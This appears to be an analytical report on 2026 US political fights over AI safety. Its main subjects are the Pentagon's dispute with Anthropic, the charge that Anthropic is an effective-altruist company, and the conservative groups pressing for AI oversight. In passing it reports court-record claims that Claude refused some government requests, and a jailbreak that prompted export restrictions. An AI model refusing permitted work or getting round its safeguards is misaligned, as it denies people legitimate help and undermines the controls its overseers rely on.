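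New York's RAISE Act drew its heaviest attack after it passed, when Leading the Future spent millions against its co-author, Alex Bores, in his race for Congress. Some of the network's best-known advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, whose software immigration agents use, rather than his donors, even though effective altruists had publicly urged one another to give to his campaign. Its strategists apparently expected Democratic voters in Manhattan to care more about deportations than about effective altruism.

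## Anthropic as the target of every charge

Critics of SB 1047 divided their suspicions among a state senator, three sponsoring groups and a start-up. By 2026, most of those suspicions were about Anthropic. Its founders warn that AI could kill everyone, effective altruists supplied much of its early money, and it supports laws that many of its competitors oppose.

### The ties and the denials

Anthropic's ties to effective altruism are older than the company. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. He has since joined Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow, used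 to be married to William MacAskill. Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried were early investors in the company.

Anthropic's leaders deny that this makes it an effective altruist organisation, and Curi and Caputo (2026) collect several of their statements in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology". Askell said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he isn't a member.

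They may well be describing themselves honestly, but people can drop a label after a scandal and keep the beliefs. Daniela Amodei's answer is hard to take at face value because she is married to one of the movement's best-known figures. But the early investments are weak evidence of who runs Anthropic now. Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy estate sold his shares, and The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* reports that the seven founders or a trust hold voting control on key matters.

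Critics also point to the company's hiring. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion article for Blaze Media, names Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute. These hires show that Anthropic wanted people who understood Biden's policies, and probably that it liked those policies. But in February 2026 it gave a board seat to Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. Sacks had already accused the company of regulatory capture in October 2025 because it supported state laws.

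### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was an early and important customer of Anthropic. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, where officials used them for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation.

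The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account of the contract history from a court petition. In that account, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, then insisted that September on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved.

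The two sides couldn't settle this by agreeing that the military would obey the law, because both exceptions concerned things that might be legal. Amodei argued in his statement that agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. No American law bans autonomous weapons outright, and Amodei objected to them mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable.

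Pentagon officials also had a serious argument that voters elect a president and a Congress to decide what the military may do, and that a supplier that keeps a right to refuse takes part of that decision for itself. They also had practical complaints. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but a commander who had seen such refusals could still reasonably wonder what the model would refuse during a war.

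Hegseth met Amodei in February 2026, and the government set a deadline for accepting its terms. Amodei refused in a statement on 26 February. He wrote that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term he said was reserved for American adversaries, and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards. He called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The second threat relied on the same law that critics accused Biden of stretching when he made AI companies file reports.

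### What Trump, Hegseth and Michael said

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, responded by calling Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He called it a "woke" company and wrote that its "Leftwing nut jobs" wanted the military to obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", quoted in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*.

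Hegseth's post the same day introduced effective altruism, accusing Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to force the military into submission. He also wrote of the company's "defective altruism" and "corporate virtue-signaling". A member of the movement's online forum copied the text into a post called *Department of War*. Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic*, a hostile commentary, said that most of the public had never heard of the philosophy he was attacking.

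He announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The letter the company received on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department and so did not affect most customers.

The dispute was not about political bias. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) lists the same two exceptions as the only unresolved points, and neither affects what Claude says about taxes, race or gender. The White House's rules on "woke AI" also exempt national security systems. Hegseth had said in January that the Pentagon's AI would not be "woke", by which he seems to have meant that it would have no ideological limits on lawful military use. In this sense, the word applies to any condition a supplier sets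 for reasons of conscience. Readers who remember Gemini's images of Vikings will therefore mistake Trump's accusation against Anthropic for a complaint about biased output.

The two exceptions also had little to do with extinction. An objection to domestic surveillance is about privacy, and someone who believes AI will never threaten anyone's survival could still make it.

OpenAI's contract makes the ideological explanation harder to believe. The company reached an agreement with the Pentagon after Anthropic's talks collapsed. According to Vesti.bg's *Президентът на Anthropic атакува OpenAI заради сделка с Пентагона*, OpenAI says that this agreement also prohibits mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The two contracts may differ on who decides whether a particular use breaks the rules, which matters a great deal to the military. But if OpenAI's description is accurate,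 the Pentagon accepted the same aims from OpenAI that it called virtue-signalling when Anthropic pursued them.

### Two statutes and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The first law focuses on hostile or malicious conduct, such as an adversary sabotaging a government system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under that law because it violated the First Amendment. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

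The second law is broader, covering anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" technology the government buys. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation made under it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control. Because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would use them to block work the department considered authorised.

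The majority wrote that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and had "no reason to doubt" that the company acted with "noble intentions", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). So the Pentagon won without having to show that Anthropic was woke, left-wing or in thrall to a philosophy. The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing contract terms, not for its public statements.

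Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. All three judges were Republican appointees, two of them Trump's. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). This is its best argument, because nearly every software licence forbids some uses and suppliers routinely change their products after selling them. A Secretary who disliked a supplier could therefore describe many ordinary companies in the same terms.

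Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still hadn't decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation applies to the department and its contractors but not to the rest of the government.

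### Cooperation during the dispute

Officials kept using Anthropic's technology while they attacked the company. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military relied on Claude for operations in the Iran war even after the talks had failed. In May, Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix security flaws, and said the whole government was handling it.

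In June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Masnick (2026) attributes the restrictions to a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reported to the government. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Masnick complains that investors who had warned that Biden would shut down powerful models cheered when Trump did. Hegseth wrote in response to the restrictions that throwing Anthropic out of the Pentagon "forever" had been right.

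The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions. Imposing them is hard to reconcile with the view that worries about AI are imaginary, because the government had treated two chatbots somewhat like weapons. Officials could reply that they feared hackers rather than extinction, but Anthropic had warned about hackers too.

### September 2026

By 10 September Michael had publicly dismissed a viral warning from an Anthropic researcher. He also confirmed that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's systems, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Two days later Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him.

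Trump responded on Monday 14 September, calling the whole thing a hoax and telling Jensen Huang of Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over." He also compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, Scribner reported. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

In another post, quoted in Mother Jones, he came closer to an argument, saying that people who warn about AI and object to data centres "are the same people" who had said climate change would end the world. He called climate change a hoax and predicted, without evidence, that the public would "find out they're working for" people who wished America ill. The claim about overlap fits some activists, but Geoffrey Hinton and Amodei did not become known by campaigning about the climate. Even if the worst climate forecasts are wrong, that doesn't show whether a model will escape human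 control.

By the next day Michael's office had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Singer at first took the post for satire. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", and Sacks repeated his charge about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists "as the enemy".

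Newspapers and commentators joined in. The New York Post called the movement a group of "woke elitists" who believed in open borders and "genderless" pronouns. It then ran a story about the partner of Nate Soares, a well-known writer on extinction risk, because she writes about sex. Forlini confirms that some effective altruists hold the views the Post described, but opinions about borders don't affect whether a machine will follow instructions. The activist Chris Rufo joked that no regulatory body "with a 'they/them'" could make a good decision.

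On 24 September Curi and Caputo reported that a memo about effective altruism had begun circulating inside the White House that week. According to Axios, the memo was drafted with Trump in mind. AFP later called it a "White House memo", which is misleading because its author, a political adviser to Trump, doesn't work there.

The author claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", that Dario and Daniela Amodei helped build the movement's network, and that their connections form "The Anthropic knot". The author also accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans, and lists abortion and veganism among their offences.

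The family and professional ties in the memo are real, but the memo does not directly connect Dario Amodei to abortion, veganism or rights for digital minds, and it mentions Bankman-Fried without linking him to those issues either. It shows that Amodei knows effective altruists and that some effective altruists hold unusual opinions, and leaves readers to infer that he shares them. The account of the memo includes no evidence that Anthropic's tests are unsound or its warnings wrong. Sources told Axios that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety, and a senior official said that aides had earlier advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

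Trump had dinner with Amodei on Sunday, 27 September, three days after the story appeared. The same day, he said of AI, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win'", according to *Let’s go and let’s win* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) noted that Trump had already rejected the kind of safeguards Amodei wanted. On Tuesday, Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

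The administration also had practical reasons for opposing a slowdown. Officials argued that China would take the lead if American companies held back. Forlini adds that they feared for the stock market, which shares in AI companies had lifted. Amodei accepts the premise about China but proposes to keep the American lead by denying China chips, which would give American companies time to be careful. This disagreement about strategy depends on how quickly Chinese companies could catch up without American hardware.

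### From the prospectus to the stock market

Anthropic told investors that the conflict could hurt its business. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, but that it feared officials' opinions of it would put off commercial customers too. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026) quotes the filing's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of the company's position on safety. Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, partly to avoid lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that the attacks had done Anthropic much harm.

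Investors still seemed willing to back Anthropic, which raised a record $81 billion on 19 November in a share sale that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," Amodei said at the Nasdaq exchange. The next morning Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He gave only contractual reasons and didn't mention wokeness or altruism. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader list than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former Trump adviser, complained about the timing because the shares were falling that morning.

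By then, while Trump's allies were calling Amodei the face of doomerism, rival executives had started attacking him for trusting AI too much. Altman said on 16 November that offering people a cure for cancer and the pampered life of a Labrador, with no control over their future, was a terrible sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that nobody should accept handing society over to machines. Amodei replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to give up their free will, according to Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând*. His critics had some basis for the charge, because he had told The New York Times in February that in some vital cases "we" really would want to hand things over to AI.

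Five days later he published his most detailed proposals for Congress. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable new model to improve its successors. Under his proposals, the government could block training or deployment if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities, and states could set stricter rules than the federal government's. He also asked Congress to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and he welcomed the White House accord.

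### Which evidence supports which charge

The November proposals strengthened the charge of regulatory capture. A power to block training is much closer to the licence Altman suggested in 2023 than to SB 53, and officials or licensed testers could use it against a newcomer. Anthropic also gives money to the politicians who would write the law. The Stanford Review found that it was the largest contributor to the campaign of Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsor of AI legislation, and the second largest contributor to the campaign of Ted Lieu, a Democrat.

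But some of the proposals would hold Anthropic back more than most of its rivals. A compulsory wait before using a new model for research would hurt whichever company has the best model. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also says it will try a waiting period of its own, though this will last only 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

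Whether Anthropic is an effective altruist company depends on what the label is used to predict. Critics have good evidence of friendships, marriages and early funding that tie the company to the movement, but these ties are much less useful for predicting who will side with Anthropic. For example, the Stanford Review counts the Future of Life Institute as part of the network behind the slowdown campaign, but the institute's president, Max Tegmark, was among those who accused Anthropic in November of trading on its reputation for safety.

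Nobody disputes that Anthropic warns of catastrophe. Its own prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The dispute is over whether it exaggerates.

The charge of political bias is the least supported. The liberal lean that people see in Claude is common to most chatbots, and critics rarely cite anything specific to Claude.

In 2026, officials often simply moved from one of these charges to another. Hegseth began with contract terms and ended with effective altruism. In another Fox appearance, quoted by Mother Jones, Michael began with "death-cult-like philosophies" and ended by saying that the campaign would lead to decisions "that benefit some of these incumbents". People who truly expect extinction may also help incumbents, but Michael would need to show which rule would help which companies. Wilcox uses Anthropic's share sale to accuse it, within a few paragraphs,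 of sincere-sounding "sci-fi warnings", left-wing ideology and a plan to rig the industry.

*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank also used Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier models to support the Pentagon in court. A buyer should take notice when a seller calls its own product dangerous, but Altman and Musk have made similar statements about AI, and the Pentagon buys from both of their companies.

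Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is a useful test of the other charges as well.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist money | Early investments from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried | $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 |
| Warnings of extinction | Yes | Yes |
| Regulation it asked for | Backed SB 53 in 2025; proposed mandatory tests in 2026 | Proposed licences in 2023; opposed SB 1047 |
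| Perceived political slant | Liberal, like most models | The most slanted in one large survey |
| Military limits | Refused to drop two | Says its contract includes both |
| Best-known political money | Public First, for stronger safeguards | Its president funds Leading the Future, for light regulation |

The two companies' money, warnings and slant are similar enough that a critic who objected to those things should have attacked both. The companies differ more on regulation, campaign spending and their dealings with the Pentagon. Those differences and Amodei's politics fit the administration's choice of target better than effective altruism or "woke" answers do.

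## Conservatives who reject the identification

In May 2026, months before Dario Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous AI models, a group of Donald Trump's supporters asked the president to take much the same power. The group included Steve Bannon, Tea Party veterans and dozens of pastors, few of whom resemble effective altruists. Many conservatives want restraints on AI for their own reasons, and they don't accept that this means siding with censors.

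### Work, children and faith

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* sorts the right into three camps. Sceptics, who are mostly religious or populist, think AI is arriving too fast. The article counts Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah among them. A small but very influential group of optimists, including David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, wants AI sooner. Most elected Republicans form the third camp. They favour business and dislike regulation, but few have strong opinions about AI, so either side might win them over.

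Many sceptics worry most about work. They expect a repeat of the factory closures that came with globalisation, only faster. At the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, said it might be worse, because workers who lose one job can usually train for another, but an AI that can learn any job a person can learn would take the new jobs too. Families would then live on government payments funded by a few AI companies, which might not pay for ever. He thought husbands would stop being breadwinners and children would become wards of the state. At the same conference, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies suggested that conservatives learn from labour unions, which have long experience of confronting new machines.

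Other reasons are religious. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* broadcast, objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits, because he thinks it puts human invention above God's creation. Many sceptics also welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on the dangers of AI. People can hold these views without believing that AI will kill everyone, and Allen thinks those who do believe it, whom he calls "doomers", exaggerate.

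Almost all of these conservatives distrust the tech companies. Toscano said in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser, represented Big Tech, "whose interests are fundamentally misaligned with the base". Amy Kremer, who chairs a group called Humans First, says the billionaires who want no limits on AI are the same ones who "deplatformed President Trump" and silenced people who questioned the official account of COVID. Sacks is angry about the same episode, but he blames the officials who pressed the companies, while Kremer blames the companies themselves. Both have a case, since officials did press Facebook and the platforms made most of their own decisions.

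### Bills and governors

Hawley has proposed the strictest federal law. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The act would require developers of the most powerful models to put them through an Energy Department testing programme before release, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. A month later the two senators proposed banning companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or lover, for minors.

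DeSantis backed a Florida AI Bill of Rights, which would require children to get a parent's permission before opening an account with a companion chatbot. Spitfire News reported that the state senate had passed it but that Daniel Perez, the speaker of the Florida House, would not hold a vote. Kremer led a group to his office to demand one. In 2025, Cox signed a Utah law that requires mental-health chatbots to tell users they aren't human and limits what companies can do with users' data.

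Only Hawley's testing bill is mainly about catastrophic risk. The child-safety proposals probably interfere with speech more than it does, because a company can't keep children off a chatbot without checking adults' ages too. Opponents of age verification and digital IDs fought the Florida bill for this reason. Their objection is serious, but it concerns privacy and access, whereas Sacks predicts that officials will police political opinions.

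### The letter of May 2026

Humans First organised the letter to Trump and sent it on 15 May. Kremer led some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol. More than 60 people signed the letter, including around three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Toscano, Miller and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter.

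The signatories wanted an executive order requiring the government to test and approve "potentially dangerous" frontier models before companies deploy them. They compared this with existing nuclear material controls and aircraft certification. As examples of dangerous models, they cited those that could help someone design a bioweapon, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. "We must have mandatory testing and government approval," Bannon told Axios for its story *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*.

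Catastrophic-risk researchers have the same worries, but the signatories added election integrity and targeted disinformation. An agency that covers those subjects could end up judging political content, as Sacks warns, and the next president, perhaps a Democrat, would inherit its powers. The signatories' conservative credentials are good evidence against the claim that only the left wants such rules, but they don't address his forecast of how officials would use the rules. Limiting the agency to tests of dangerous abilities would do more to address it.

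Axios reported that most people in the White House wanted to keep regulation light, and that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. Trump eventually signed a pared-back order on AI oversight, which Kremer claimed as a win.

### "A censorship power play"

Sacks dismissed Humans First as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language", according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. The same phrase appears in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in Jordan Schachtel's The Dossier. According to that article, the donors behind effective altruism are Bay Area progressives whom conservatives would never listen to, so they built a group that looked conservative and recruited Allen as a co-founder. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck then signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out of a meeting that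 the Future of Life Institute had arranged in New Orleans. An account published by the Institute for Family Studies describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union representatives and allies of Bernie Sanders.

Schachtel is right about who founded Humans First. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in California in January 2026. The center's lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047. The center also lent the group money, and in the summer Kremer said the group had not repaid the loan and wouldn't say how large it was. Dustin Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, had been a major donor to the center.

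Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that her group had taken no money from Moskovitz and was separate from the center by the time she joined. Nobody has produced evidence of a direct payment from him, but an unpaid loan from an organisation he funded is an indirect link. Because she refused to give the amount, it is hard to judge how much the group depended on the loan.

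Humans First started with a left wing and a right wing. At a March meeting in a New York church hall, Allen represented the MAGA side, and one of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, a veteran of the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign group. A month later Humans First relaunched as a conservative group with Kremer in charge. She says the original arrangement could never have worked because left and right campaign so differently. According to Transformer, accusations that the group was a front for effective altruists also seem to have played a significant part in the change.

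The relaunch didn't satisfy critics. Berrien pointed out in *Fake MAGA?* that the group used Action Network, a platform built for progressive campaigns, which is a fair criticism of a group that calls itself conservative. But he also wrote as if the group had retreated from its "America First" position by calling itself nonpartisan, when the nonpartisan description came first. One Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in a Humans First photograph were AI-generated.

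There is much less evidence for the censorship half of the charge. Schachtel says Humans First wants to "impose content governance standards", but he names no proposal from the group that would regulate the opinions a model may express.

Schachtel also has an interest in the dispute. Transformer describes him as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action. Sacks backs that group, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It isn't clear whether Schachtel already worked there when he wrote about Humans First. If such ties discredited an argument, they would discredit his as well as Kremer's.

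### What would count against infiltration

The record shows that people with ties to effective altruism founded Humans First and looked for a leader whom conservatives would trust. Schachtel's claim that effective altruists infiltrated the right goes far beyond this one organisation, and he protects it from contrary evidence. He concedes that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine, then says the coalition's architects "harvested them". By that reasoning, no conservative's support, sincere or not, can count against his claim. The Bull Moose Project argues similarly that the effective altruist network hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". If the network had hired only Democrats, it would have looked partisan, so either choice would have confirmed the group's suspicions.

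One testable version of the theory predicts that conservatives whom effective altruists persuaded changed their minds after meeting them. But Hawley published a book attacking the big technology companies in 2021, and in September 2023 he and Blumenthal proposed a licensing body for AI, more than two years before Humans First existed. This is good evidence against the theory, but it is not conclusive. Blumenthal's office had one of the AI fellows from the programme that Open Philanthropy funded, so a critic could say that the influence started earlier.

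We would also expect a front group to side with its backers when their interests conflict with its members'. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reports that Humans First published a platform in October that includes visa restrictions, whereas critics usually accuse effective altruists of wanting open borders. The group has also put much of its effort into protests against data centres, although one of the best-known writers debunking claims about their water use is an effective altruist. However, its demand for government approval of new models is close to what the Center for AI Safety might want. If Humans First repaid the loan, named its donors and kept all these positions, its critics ought to drop the charge, but they would have been right if it gave up the data-centre protests because a funder objected.

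The theory also has to explain people whom nobody recruited. A 2025 Pew poll found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. At a Humans First protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer's reporter met Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Most knew little about the group beyond its name. They had come to stop a data centre in their area. Outside money can help organise people who are already angry, as it did with the Tea Party, which Nancy Pelosi dismissed as "astroturf" in 2009.

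Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites sources familiar with the administration who said that nobody in Humans First had any access or influence in the White House, despite the talk of infiltration. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* calls effective altruism the White House's "internal boogeyman", a way to explain away any doubt about unrestrained AI. Its writer doesn't simply trust the companies' warnings either, and thinks people should question what Anthropic claims as it prepares for a share sale.

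### Selling safety to the right

Some safety researchers openly tried to win over Republicans. In November 2024, staff at AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research, published *Making a conservative case for alignment*. They argued that keeping AI from overpowering humanity is conservative in the most basic sense, because it preserves what earlier generations built. They also argued on nationalist grounds that an AI outside anyone's control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI would.

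AE Studio's staff didn't want to slow AI down. They hoped for what they call a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the speed or ability a developer loses by making a system safer. It is negative if the safety work improves the product, as when training chatbots to follow instructions made them more useful as well as more polite. A government could then fund safety research on the scale of the Manhattan Project without falling behind China. The argument is much less persuasive where safety requires a large sacrifice of speed or ability, and the staff doubted that Republicans would tolerate one. They also disclosed that they were lobbying for the kind of research their own company does.

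Schachtel could quote parts of this as a plan for infiltration, although the company's staff advised against feigning allegiance and wanted more genuine conservatives to make the case. In the company's survey, more than 98 percent of effective altruists and alignment researchers described themselves as something other than conservative, and staff reported that lawmakers responded best when they approached them as "authentically in-group".

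Miller, a conservative who has long taken part in effective altruist discussions, called superintelligent AI a false god in his 2025 speech. He later told effective altruists that he is an agnostic and has no objection to some genetic screening. He may sincerely worry about extinction, but some of his religious listeners probably assumed that he shared more of their beliefs than he does.

Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who recommended Kremer to the center, now runs the Alliance for Secure AI. He and his wife Randan told Shapira in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* that they recruit Republicans, parents and faith leaders. Others doubt they can work with people they disagree with about nearly everything else. "They don't like Donald Trump, and there's no way I wanted Kamala Harris," Kremer said of the left-wing organisers. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside both parties,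 left when the movement split. In New Jersey, progressives considering joining the protest worried that Humans First stood for white nationalism. Some people in AI safety suspect many conservatives would lose interest once a chatbot shared their politics.

The partners also want different things in the long run. Many effective altruists would welcome very powerful AI if someone could make it safe. Allen's objection to transhumanism would apply even to safe AI. A Christian conservative who helps delay the technology may therefore be giving more time to people who still hope to build it.

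The American Conservative warned in September that by 2028 the Republicans could become the party of unrestrained AI and the Democrats the party of scepticism. After the midterms, Democratic strategists were already treating AI regulation as their issue. In *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, Riccardi called DeSantis the most notable Republican to distance himself from Trump's position.

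## What the word "safety" came to cost

Under Trump, the federal government kept testing AI models for dangerous abilities, but officials mostly stopped calling this work "safety". The term lost more support than the testing did, so the two need to be discussed separately.

A word is a political liability if people lose something by using it or gain something by dropping it. Evidence could include a renamed office, a term deleted from an official document, a lost job or grant, a dropped policy, or an advocate who starts describing the same work differently. None of these shows the motive. An official may drop "safety" because he thinks it means censorship, but he may also want to beat China, please the companies that lobby him, protect share prices or avoid regulation of any kind.

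### Paris and the first cuts

Vance opened his speech at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 by saying that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, the title of the conference "a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told the summit. It would be won by building, he said, from power plants to chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025).

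Vance's main reason was economic. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", a line that the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes with approval. According to The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative outlet, he also argued that too much aversion to risk stifles innovation and fuels ideological censorship, and he cited the EU's Digital Services Act. But he added that this didn't mean all concerns about safety "go out the window". The sentence about hand-wringing belongs to his argument about growth, and business groups heard it that way. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

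The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or the spread of disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). Britain had a Labour government, so American conservatives weren't alone in thinking "safety" had come to cover too much. British ministers may also have wanted to please Washington.

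Axios (2025) reported on 20 February that the administration was targeting the American institute in its mass firing of probationary employees, who are recent hires with little job protection. Axios connected the move with Vance's speech and noted that nobody from the institute had been invited to Paris. But Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was targeting probationary employees throughout the government, and the institute was so new that most of its staff were on probation. It would have been exposed under any name, so the firings are weak evidence that the word "safety" made it a target.

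### One agreement, three fields

A revised research agreement from early March 2025 is better evidence. NIST sent it to the members of a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that it had set up to work with the institute. *Wired* reported the changes, and EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* reproduces its story. NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and it now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also removed work on tools for tracing where content came from and for labelling synthetic content.

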